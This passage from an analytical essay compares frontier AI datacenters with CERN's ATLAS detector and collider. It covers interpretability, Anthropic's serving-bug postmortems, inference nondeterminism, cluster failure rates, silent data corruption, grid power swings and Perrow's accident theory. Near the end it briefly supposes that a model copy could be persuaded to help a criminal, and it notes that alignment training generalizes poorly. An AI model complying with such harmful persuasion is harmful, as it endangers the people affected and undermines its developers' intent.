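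None of these machines clearly has the most parts, because the count depends on what one treats as a single part. Colossus 2 has many more accelerators than the collider has magnets. But Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* describes a rack of 72 GPUs as operating like a single giant accelerator, and by that count Fairwater has only about 2,400 main parts, a quarter as many as the collider has magnets. If one counts transistors instead, a single GPU of the generation in these sites has 208 billion. If one counts pieces that people have to fit together, ITER has the most, at about a million. The row doesn't show how varied the parts are or how much they depend on one another, and the third step of the argument, that AI systems are as complex as the instruments, requires both.

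Data centers and scientific instruments can't be ranked by cabling or data channels either. The news site 3DTested reported in a headline that Fairwater has enough optical fiber to circle the Earth four and a half times, or about 180,000 kilometers. ATLAS has about 3,000 kilometers of cable. But a cable can hold hundreds of fibers, so the Fairwater figure may be the length of individual fibers and the ATLAS figure the length of whole cables. ATLAS's 100 million channels also reflect how much the detector observes, and a data center has no equivalent.

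The software row remains incomplete. ATLAS (2022) reported 4 million lines of C++, and the code has been publicly readable since December 2018, but no comparable count for Colossus 2 or Fairwater appears to be public. Even a full count would need careful interpretation, because it would mix what the ATLAS developers distinguish as the essential complexity of their physics problem and the accidental complexity of their tools and procedures. It would also leave out an AI model's weights, which are not lines of code.

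Staff comparisons depend on who is counted. ATLAS has more than 5,500 members and almost 3,000 scientific authors, according to CERN's *The ATLAS Experiment*, but they work at institutes around the world, and many of them analyze the data rather than run the detector. The figure of hundreds for Fairwater covers only people on site, not the researchers who design the models or the engineers who design the chips. Counting only on-site workers, the AI facility seems to have a small staff for its price, as one would expect when it consists largely of copies of the same equipment.

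AI sites are much quicker to build. SpaceXAI cleared land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, had the first cluster running by October and reached the present size by June 2026. The collider took 12 years. Money and urgency explain part of the difference, but a company can only build this fast if it buys nearly everything as a finished product. The build time for Colossus 2 leaves out the years Nvidia and ASML spent on development, while the collider's 12 years include much of the equivalent work.

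The instruments have clearly been in service longer than the data centers. CERN's engineers had 18 years to learn how one collider behaves, and they rebuilt parts of it during that time. By early December 2026, Colossus 2 had been running at its present size for less than six months, and its owner was already adding a third building.

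## Does anyone understand a frontier AI system as a whole?

The argument's fourth step, that nobody understands a whole frontier AI system, is probably true. But no physicist understands all of ATLAS, the Large Hadron Collider's largest detector, either, and physicists still used it to discover the Higgs boson. Their methods let thousands of people use knowledge that no one person holds, which raises the question of whether the same methods could work for AI.

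### How physicists run a detector that none of them fully understands

Designing, building and starting up ATLAS took 18 years and nearly 3,000 experts at 175 institutions. Tuertscher, Garud and Kumaraswamy (2014) found in *Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN* that none of these experts knew enough to dictate the design. The physicists couldn't reuse the designs of earlier detectors, and two groups with rival plans had merged to form ATLAS. They could test the complete machine only after installing it 100 meters underground, where replacing a part would be extremely difficult. A manager couldn't simply give orders either, because the institutions had only an unenforceable memorandum between them.

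The collaboration set up review panels to choose among the designs, and the advocates of each option had to justify it to other specialists. The physicists took little on trust, even from recognized experts, so the advocates had to spell out their assumptions. In the process, each group learned some of what its neighbors knew. Tuertscher and colleagues call the result interlaced knowledge, and say it let the groups work separately on different subsystems and still notice when a choice in one would cause trouble in another. Everyone could also consult the same documents, software tools and simulations. The written record for 1992 to 2005 includes 2,419 technical notes.

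Meetings keep this knowledge current. *How Superorganisms Change*, a paper by the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, describes the most common kind of talk at CERN meetings, the status report, in which a group tells the others what it has done with its equipment or data and what problems it has run into. In Knorr Cetina's account, these reports add up to "an uninterrupted hum of self-knowledge". Physicists wanted the same detail about everything they used. In 1989, one who wondered whether an old computer that recorded an experiment's data would survive the next run asked the manufacturer how much of the time such machines work at each age.

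Physicists also set a demanding standard for understanding a machine. According to Knorr Cetina's *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, they understand a detector when they know what output each process inside it produces. This requires measuring the detector's flaws. If it registers only 80 of every 100 electrons, for example, they can scale up their count to make up for the missing 20. Knorr Cetina counted up to nine such figures for a single type of particle in one search for a particle called the top quark.

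Physicists account for flaws they can't correct in an error estimate, which one physicist described as "a way to measure our ignorance". The estimate also covers disagreements among theorists. In early 1991, theorists had about 45 competing descriptions of the particles inside a proton, and physicists preferred to repeat a calculation with all of them and count the spread of the results as an error. Because each result comes with an error estimate, people can use results from parts of the detector they know little about.

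For *Organizational complexity in big science*, Merz and Sorgner (2022) interviewed 30 members of the ATLAS collaboration. Knorr Cetina had found few formal rules in earlier, smaller collaborations, but the ATLAS physicists typically called theirs bureaucratic, with search committees, elections and many steps of approval for each new result. The collaboration leaves the collider to CERN, so most of its members don't have to master a second enormous machine. They still have to consult the collider's experts to make sense of its performance, and a coordinator on CERN's staff manages the connection between the two. Merz and Sorgner conclude that such measures move complexity elsewhere instead of reducing it.

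So the fourth step is also true of ATLAS, and outsiders may be able to check a machine that no single person understands. A better test is whether someone understands each part and whether others can rely on that person's knowledge.

### The three layers of an AI system

The buildings and hardware of a frontier AI system pass this test, its software mostly passes, and the model's weights fail.

Engineers designed the buildings, power supply, cooling, network and chips, so drawings and specifications exist for almost all of this equipment, although no one company holds them all. The equipment can still behave unexpectedly, as when backup power units caused oscillations in the electricity grid or when a faulty chip gives a wrong result without an error message. But engineers can usually find the cause by measuring, much as physicists do with a detector.

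People also wrote the software, increasingly with the help of AI, and a programmer with access can read any line of it. But there is so much of it, and it keeps changing, which makes it hard to understand as a whole. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Each kind needs its own optimizations, so engineers have to check any change on all of them. The engineers also depend on software from outside the company, such as the compiler that translates programs into instructions for Google's chips. ATLAS is easier to understand in this respect because physicists can't replace its parts every week.

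The weights are different because software sets them during training, and nobody even writes a specification for them. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the policy writer Dean Ball says neural networks are grown more than designed, but points out that researchers can measure everything inside them exactly. Particle physicists are in almost the opposite position. They never see the particles and have to infer them from faint signals, but they can explain how the detector produces those signals. AI researchers can look up any number in a model but often can't explain what it contributes.

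Interpretability researchers try to work this out. One obstacle is that a model has to store more concepts than it has neurons, the small units that make up the network, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts into "features". By 2024 they had found tens of millions of features in versions of Claude and GPT-4. Ball considered this surprisingly good progress but thought it covered only a small fraction of what the models contain. Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher at Anthropic, warned that most features might be so rare that finding them could be effectively impossible, and compared them to dark matter. A list of features also doesn't explain how the model combines them into an answer.

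In late 2026, developers still could not fully explain how frontier AI systems work. That December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Such training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, but attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Engineers who knew how the weights produce that behavior would have a much better chance of predicting where a change would hold.

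Ball suspects that part of the problem is permanent. He draws on the scientist Stephen Wolfram's view that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them, even if you know all their rules. If neural networks are like this, nobody can write a short explanation that predicts everything a model does, and forcing models to be understandable might make them less capable.

This is a good argument against anyone who demands a perfect explanation, but an overseer usually has narrower questions, such as whether a model will help a stranger make a weapon. People can often predict some things about a system without predicting everything. In Simon's example of the insulated building, one thermometer per room is enough, even though nobody can follow every molecule of air. Ball himself expects developers to make models fairly predictable.

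Developers can also improve a model without understanding its weights, by keeping the changes that do well in tests. Knorr Cetina found a similar approach among molecular biologists. When something went wrong, they tried variations until something worked, while the physicists she studied investigated the problem until they knew the reason. The biologists were very successful, and they could argue that attempts to understand a living organism soon reach their limits. In AI, this approach can produce an excellent model, but it gives an overseer evidence mainly about the cases that people have tried.

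### Three bugs at once

Engineers can also take weeks to understand the software, even though people wrote it. In August 2025, users of Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate bugs, all in the systems that run the models rather than in the weights.

The first bug appeared on August 5. Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming feature that would let its Sonnet 4 model take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. A routing error sent about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, and some users got worse answers. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they balanced the load among servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. Some people were affected repeatedly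 because the system tended to send their follow-up messages to the same server. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

Engineers introduced the second bug on August 25, when they applied a faulty setting to servers with Google's chips. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then choosing one, usually from among the most likely. With the faulty setting, the software occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors.

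The history of the third bug began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that on Google's chips, the software sometimes dropped the most likely token, even at a setting that should always choose it. They added a workaround. By August 2025, they thought they had found the underlying cause. Some parts of the calculation used 16 bits for each number and others used 32, so different parts could give the highest probability to different tokens. In late August, the engineers installed new code to fix this and removed the workaround, which they believed they no longer needed.

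But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler. The software used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work perfectly once and fail the next time.

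The bugs were harder to find because they occurred together. They caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints seemed contradictory and didn't point to a single cause. Many users noticed nothing wrong.

Anthropic's usual tests missed all this. Its engineers ran benchmarks, checked samples by hand and tried out changes on small groups first, but they relied too much on tests with noisy results. Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, which partly concealed faults in the software around it. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in load balancing, which looked routine.

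For most of August, the complaints seemed like normal variation, and Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its engineers removed the faulty setting on September 2 and corrected the routing on September 4. They withdrew the code behind the third bug from one model that same day and from another on September 12. They never reproduced that bug on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code there too as a precaution. On September 12, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes.

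This case supports the fourth step only in part. The engineers found the causes with the help of users' examples, so they could obtain the knowledge they needed. But they had to assemble it from several places, and the compiler's developers had to help with the final repair. An outside inspector who ran the same benchmarks in August would probably have found nothing wrong.

### The same trouble in 2026

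Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three separate problems, which arose the following spring in its programming tools. One began on March 4, when the company reduced Claude's default level of reasoning in Claude Code to shorten delays. It reversed the change on April 7 after users complained. Another began on April 16, when it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one measure, and engineers withdrew the instruction after four days.

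The change of March 26 was the hardest to diagnose. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that Claude can see why it took each step. To save time and money, engineers wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The code had passed several reviews by people and by software, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticized the seven weeks that users had waited for an explanation.

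Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't usually publish as much technical detail as it did in 2025, and outsiders often have far less information than that. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the companies identified no common cause, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the overlap was a coincidence or all three services depended on something that failed.

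### Why the same prompt can get different answers

Even when everything works, the same prompt can get different answers. One reason is that the software usually chooses at random among the likely tokens. But answers still differ when engineers turn this off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces these differences to rounding, which can change with the number of other people using the service.

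Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits of each number and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds the result back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still matters. To work efficiently, a server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the chip divides up long sums. The totals then differ very slightly. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

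To see how often this happens, the company's researchers asked an open model from the Qwen family about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the random choice turned off. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on the size of the batch, all the answers were identical. The change made the system slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, though the researchers had done little to optimize their version.

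Small differences of this kind can also disrupt training. In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The software that generated the answers and the software that adjusted the weights calculated slightly different probabilities. Without a correction, the model's rewards collapsed partway through the run. When the researchers made the two calculations match exactly, training went smoothly.

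So this variation has a full explanation, and engineers can remove it if they accept slower service. Until they do, an outside tester who gets two different answers to the same prompt can't easily tell whether the company changed something in between.

### What changes when AI writes most of the code

Programmers have traditionally learned much of what they know about a system by writing it. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI now writes most of its production code, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

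*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, reports how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, can complete research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, the agents finished an estimated 46 percent of such tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing code that serves models. So people still do most of the work on serving software, where misunderstandings have already caused trouble, as with the bugs of August 2025.

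Neither company's figures measure understanding. A person can steer a change by saying what the code should do and approving the result, without learning how the code works. And the changes that DeepMind's AI made alone may have been trivial.

The argument that understanding will decline starts from how people acquire it. The ATLAS physicists learned about other subsystems by defending their own designs and questioning everyone else's. An engineer who only approves finished code skips most of that effort, and AI can produce code faster than anyone can read it closely. Review doesn't fully make up for this, since the Claude Code bug of March 2026 got past several human reviewers. Another danger is that nobody will remember why an AI agent added a piece of code. Even the engineers who knew why they had added the December 2024 workaround misjudged what would happen when they removed it.

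But AI can help people understand code they have lost track of. After Anthropic found the March 26 bug, it tested whether its models could have caught it in review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, while the older Opus 4.6 didn't. This was only one bug, and the engineers already knew which changes to examine, but it shows that an AI reviewer can notice something that careful people missed. AI can also write formal proofs that software has certain properties.

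Some evidence also comes from the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California. Its control system has more than 230,000 variables, and its operators often have to call on specialists who each know one subsystem. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant for these operators. An operator types a request in ordinary language, and the assistant finds the relevant variables, retrieves old data and writes the necessary programs. For one experiment, this cut preparation time from several hours to a few minutes.

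Before it starts, the assistant writes a complete plan that the operator can inspect, and it needs the operator's approval for any command that changes the machine's settings. It also records everything it does. An AI company could require similar plans and records from the agents that write its code, which could serve some of the same purposes as the technical notes and status reports at ATLAS. But the physicists read one another's notes and argued about them, and engineers would have to do the same with the agents' records. Hellert and colleagues measured how much time the assistant saved, but did not measure whether the operators came to know their machine better.

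## How does complexity affect reliability?

Nobody can predict which accelerator in a frontier AI system will break next, but engineers can estimate how often one will, and they plan large training runs around that estimate. The claim in the argument's last step that failures in these systems are hard to foresee is therefore only partly true of the hardware.

### How often a cluster breaks

Suppose a part runs for an average of m hours before it fails, so it fails at a rate of 1/m per hour. If a machine has N such parts and they fail independently, the rates add up to N/m. If any one failure stops the whole machine, its mean time between failures, M, is

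M = m ÷ N

Some old strings of Christmas lights work this way, because one dead bulb turns off all the others. A string of 100 bulbs goes dark 100 times as often as a single bulb would, even though the string is simple.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model it trained on 16,384 GPUs, counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. About 78 percent came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. By the formula, each GPU, together with its share of the servers, network and software, ran for almost six years between failures. That is respectable for a single device, but at the same rate a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 30 minutes. (Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, give an interval of 2.78 hours for the Llama run, which matches a count of all 466 interruptions, including the 47 planned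 ones.)

The rule describes the trend well but poorly predicts the failure rate of any particular cluster. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another figure from Meta, 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. Scaled up by the rule, that would mean a failure every 30 minutes on 16,384 GPUs, about six times as often as in the Llama run.

The rule can also be too optimistic. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server has eight GPUs, a job on 100,000 GPUs should fail every 50 minutes, but Meta's production data show a failure every 18 minutes. Different hardware or the larger network, which spans several buildings, might explain the gap.

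### How often to save

Since failures are certain, the software regularly saves a checkpoint. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means losing more work when something breaks. If each save takes C minutes and the job saves every T minutes, saving uses up a fraction C/T of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves, so it destroys T/2 minutes of work, which is a fraction T/(2M). The total loss is smallest when these two fractions are equal. That gives a formula that John Young published in 1974:

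T = √(2 × C × M)

If each save takes one minute and a failure occurs every 3.1 hours, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes, and the job loses about 10 percent of its time. With a failure every 30 minutes, the best interval falls to 8 minutes and the loss rises to 26 percent. Using six times as many GPUs therefore multiplies the share of time lost by about two and a half.

If a save took one second instead of one minute, the loss on the larger cluster would fall from 26 percent to about 3 percent. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, can save after every training step while losing less than 0.9 percent. Its software keeps backup copies on other machines in the cluster, so it doesn't have to fetch them from distant storage, and places them so that one failure shouldn't destroy both copies.

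Young's formula leaves out restart time. According to Salpekar and colleagues, a restart on 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes even after Meta's engineers had worked to shorten it. Just reconnecting the GPUs to one another took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart left 8 minutes for training, or 44 percent of the time.

### Keeping one failure from stopping everything

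Meta's engineers solved much of this problem by changing the design so that a single failure no longer stops the whole job. They divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with thousands of GPUs, a complete copy of the model and its own share of the data. The groups exchange results after every step. When a GPU fails, only its group stops. Once the group is ready to rejoin, it copies the current weights from a healthy group while the others train the next step. It contributes nothing to that step's update, but afterward all the groups have the same weights.

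In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the pause after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 percent. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant effect on the quality of the finished model, but they had to extrapolate from experiments with 256 GPUs.

In Simon's terms, the engineers made the cluster more nearly decomposable. Google has done something similar. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a local failure used to delay the job by 10 minutes or more while the system waited for healthy machines. The delay is now tens of seconds, and the job continues at about 97 percent of its normal speed without the failed group of chips.

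Google can also work around broken hardware by changing which racks are connected. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes switches that use tiny mirrors to redirect light between racks of 64 chips, so a spare rack anywhere in the machine can replace a broken one. A machine with 9,216 of Google's newest training chips can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and still have 16 spare racks.

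ByteDance's software often removes a whole group of suspect machines without first identifying the faulty one. This takes some healthy machines out of service, but waiting for an exact diagnosis could leave thousands of GPUs idle. The company also plans for human error. Its engineers keep changing the code during runs that last months, so the software can delay a change until a failure forces a restart anyway, and it can restore the previous version if the new one causes trouble.

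With such methods, ByteDance achieved up to 97 percent effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs, and Meta achieved 95 to 97 percent on 32,000. Google reported 97 percent for the first Gemini model and 93 percent for Gemini 2.5, which it trained at a larger scale and across several data centers. The companies don't all define the measure exactly the same way, but Google's lower figure for Gemini 2.5 and Meta's 80 percent on 98,000 GPUs suggest that scale still makes reliability harder to achieve, though far less so than the simple rule implies.

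### Errors that nobody has seen before

A formula based on average failure rates works best for familiar kinds of failure. Glenn Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, describes a year spent supporting the training of a giant model at Microsoft. The GPUs were among the first produced, and the processors, network cards and packaging were also new. Rare faults that testing had missed appeared when training began at full scale. Some produced cryptic error messages that nobody had seen before, so no automatic system could deal with them. Specialists had to watch the run day and night to find the faults.

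This is one engineer's recollection, from a talk arguing against building such clusters, but failure records from elsewhere support part of it. Over three months, ByteDance's software identified 38,236 failures with a clear signal, such as an error message, and 5,948 without one. The second group included jobs that stopped making progress. *Mycroft* (2025) calls these "gray failures" because training halts with no obvious alert and the GPUs may sit idle until someone notices.

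Even a clear symptom can have several causes. In one month, 62 of ByteDance's largest jobs failed because a program tried to access memory it wasn't allowed to use. Engineers traced 41 of those failures to their own code and 21 to the hardware or other infrastructure.

Meta has partly automated this diagnosis. Its software traces which GPUs are waiting for which others until it finds the one holding up the rest. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. But Meta's engineers chose the failures themselves and ran the test on jobs with hundreds of GPUs, so it's unclear from the test how well the software would handle a fault like the ones Lockwood saw.

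### Wrong answers without an error message

The most troublesome hardware fault is silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong result and reports no error. For example, it might calculate 7 times 8 as 54. This is extremely rare in ordinary computing, but *Gemini* (2023) predicted that it would affect training every week or two because the run used so many chips. Training may also trigger the fault, since heavy training loads can bring out defects that factory tests would miss (*LLM-PRISM*, 2026).

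Accelerators then spread the error when they exchange results. A single wrong number can enter the update that every copy of the model receives, and by then it is hard to tell which machine produced it. In one case at Meta, 32 neighboring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers traced those weights to a server and used diagnostic tools to confirm that it was faulty.

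Many errors do much less damage. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) deliberately introduced faults while training small models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults caused a brief jump in the model's prediction error, while others left the weights permanently different from those of a fault-free run. *TrainSDC* (2026) warns that the size of the initial disturbance doesn't show how harmful an error will be. A large disturbance may fade as training continues, while another may bias every later update.

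Engineers look for silent corruption in several ways:

- They watch for sudden changes in training statistics. Altenbernd and Wiesner found that repeating the latest training step after such a warning could effectively limit the damage.
- They run the same calculation twice and compare the results. Meta trains a small job repeatedly on individual servers and looks for one whose saved weights differ.
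- They build tests into the chips. Google's Ironwood chips repeat a random sample of calculations during moments when part of the chip would otherwise be idle, and this has found defective chips that every other test had missed.

The second method works only if healthy machines always give identical results. To ensure this, Meta's engineers had to turn off some of the optimizations that make training fast.

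Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run to silent corruption. In its later job on 32,000 GPUs, 37 of 678 interruptions came from corruption or related numerical problems, and engineers traced all 37 to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. The share may have risen only because Meta got better at detecting these errors, since undetected ones aren't counted. Nobody knows how many small errors remain in the weights of finished models, but most are probably harmless because training tolerates a lot of numerical noise.

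### When power demand swings

The formula for failures also assumes that parts fail independently, but a problem with their shared electricity supply can affect many parts at once. The accelerators put an unusual strain on that supply because they compute and pause in unison.

Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* why the timing of power swings matters as well as their size. Long transmission lines and the shafts of power-plant turbines have natural frequencies, and repeated swings in power at those frequencies can build up into large oscillations. In the training job they measured, power rose and fell mainly at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second, close to some of these frequencies. A large training job could produce bigger swings than a faulty generating unit in Florida did in January 2019,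 when power swung by about 200 megawatts until operators disconnected the unit.

Equipment near the accelerators is already wearing out. Bloomberg reporter Naureen Malik interviewed more than three dozen power experts for *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), and several described broken cranks in gas engines. Some sites had to replace batteries within months or even weeks, a problem the advisory firm Uptime Institute also described to Malik. One person said that turbines had cracked at the Colossus facility in Memphis, whose owner didn't respond to Bloomberg. A person who helps finance data centers said that some were running only about 80 percent of the time. Each of these last two claims comes from a single unnamed source.

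Some measures that protect a training run add to the problem. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that when a cluster saves a checkpoint, its power use drops sharply, then rises sharply again tens of seconds later.

Engineers can smooth the power swings with dummy calculations, limits built into the chips, or energy storage in the racks. All of these have drawbacks. Choukse and colleagues tested a program that runs dummy calculations, and it slowed training by less than 5 percent but wasted electricity and kept many ordinary processors busy. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* reports that the smoothing equipment in some newer Nvidia racks lasts only one to two years.

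Data centers can also disturb the grid by disconnecting from it. When the voltage dips briefly, protective equipment may switch a site to backup power to keep its computers safe. If several large sites do this at once, the grid suddenly has far more electricity than it needs. A presentation published by CIGRE USNC (2025), an association of grid engineers, lists two events in Dominion's area in which several data centers disconnected simultaneously, each time removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand. Texas had an event of similar size.

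In May 2026 NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued an alert about such events. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions, such as collecting data on how each computing site behaves, testing new sites before they operate and installing recorders. NERC addressed it to grid companies, although Malik describes it as a requirement for big data centers. The companies had to report back by August 3 but face no penalty for leaving the actions undone. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) sets December 2026 as the target for its board to approve a binding standard. NERC also plans to make large computing sites register and comply with its rules.

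### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of failures like these in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, where parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, where trouble spreads before anyone can step in.

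A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex, but people there usually have time to improvise when something goes wrong. Perrow thought that nuclear plants were both complex and tightly coupled, and that adding safety devices could make things worse by creating more interactions. He also thought managers faced a dilemma, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to use their judgment, while tightly coupled ones need strict central rules.

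Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied with studies of what they called high-reliability organizations. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control seemed to have both of Perrow's properties, yet they had very few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, backups for people as well as equipment, and a culture in which staff report their own mistakes. They also found that carriers get around Perrow's dilemma by following the usual hierarchy when things are calm and shifting authority in an emergency to whoever knows most about the problem.

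The two theories are hard to test against each other. Perrow didn't say how often accidents should happen, so a long safe period can't refute him. His critics can respond to any accident by saying that the organization wasn't highly reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried anyway in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The record looked excellent from outside, but Sagan found a series of close calls, including some that safety measures had helped to cause. He concluded that Perrow's theory fit the evidence better.

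### The collider's accident in 2008

The Large Hadron Collider had its worst accident on September 19, 2008, nine days after protons first circulated in it. No protons were in the machine at the time. Engineers were raising the current in one section of the ring when a badly made joint between two magnets heated up. An electric arc formed and burned through the wall of a vessel containing liquid helium. The helium rushed into the surrounding vacuum, which keeps the magnets cold, and turned to gas. CERN had installed relief valves for such a leak, but the helium escaped about ten times as fast as they could handle.

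The pressure pushed magnets off their supports and in places tore their anchors out of the concrete floor. About 6 tonnes of helium escaped. Nobody was hurt, but CERN had to remove 53 magnets for repair or replacement, and protons didn't circulate again until November 2009.

The accident fits the tight-coupling half of Perrow's theory very well, because the power supply shut down within about a second and that was already too late. The evidence for the other half, complex interaction, is more mixed. A wiring fault did its worst damage through pressure in the insulation, but the designers had foreseen a helium leak and only underestimated its size. Engineers also later found in their temperature records that the same part of the ring had been slightly too warm a few days earlier, so they could have caught the fault if they had known what to look for.

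CERN's response supports Perrow's critics. It installed far more sensitive detectors for the joints, more relief valves and stronger anchors. It also ran the collider at about half its design energy until it reinforced the joints in 2013 and 2014. No comparable accident happened before the machine shut down in 2026. This is only one machine, but it suggests that an organization can learn to run a tightly coupled system safely if it has time. The collider had been running for only nine days when the accident happened, whereas aircraft carrier crews could draw on decades of practice.

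### Perrow's theory and AI clusters

A training run is loosely coupled in the sense that engineers can stop the job, investigate for as long as they like and restart from a checkpoint, losing little more than time and money. Most of its failures are the ordinary kind that Perrow called incidents, even though thousands of accelerators depend on one another at every step. Dividing a cluster into groups loosens the coupling further. Silent corruption is an exception, because an error can get into the checkpoints before anyone notices.

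The theory fits the power supply much better. Swings and disconnections happen within seconds, leave operators little or no time to respond, and can affect people who have nothing to do with AI. Some of the danger comes from protective equipment, as Perrow would have expected. Software for serving models can also have complex interactions. Anthropic found this when removing a workaround exposed a hidden fault, but its engineers could withdraw the change.

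AI companies have some of the habits of high-reliability organizations. They keep spare machines, practice with deliberate failures and publish detailed accounts of what broke. But they replace their hardware every few years and often start using it at full scale almost immediately, so their staff rarely get the long experience with one machine that CERN's engineers had.

### A reliable machine can produce an unreliable model

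All these figures describe whether the machine carries out its calculations, not whether the finished model answers truthfully, follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests. A cluster can carry out every calculation correctly for three months and still produce a model that does none of these things. Lockwood notes that a training run can also look stable at first and later fail badly enough to make weeks of work useless, and that the cause can be the data or the model's design as well as the hardware.

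A machine can fail even when its parts work as designed. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in software-controlled systems, often cites the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its software most likely mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for a landing and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air, even though the legs and the software both worked as their designers intended.

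The methods that make clusters reliable also don't make a model's behavior reliable. A spare accelerator is useful because it probably won't have the same fault as the one it replaces. A second copy of a model has the same weights, so if one copy can be persuaded to help a criminal, they all can. Restoring a checkpoint recovers lost training progress, but it doesn't undo the effects of an answer that a user has already read.

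## Does complexity keep frontier AI in few hands?

Only a handful of companies train frontier models. In the last step of the argument, complexity is the reason, but there are other possible reasons, and the simplest is fixed cost. A developer has to pay for research and training before it has any users, and that cost is the same whether the finished model serves a thousand people or a billion. A large company can spread the cost over more users, and this would be true even if the models were simple.

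Complexity could help keep frontier AI in few hands in two ways. People who run large training jobs learn things that they never write down, and the more complex the system, the more newcomers have to learn for themselves. A more complex system also gives developers more to get wrong, and small mistakes combine when a product needs many things to go right at once.

### The O-ring model

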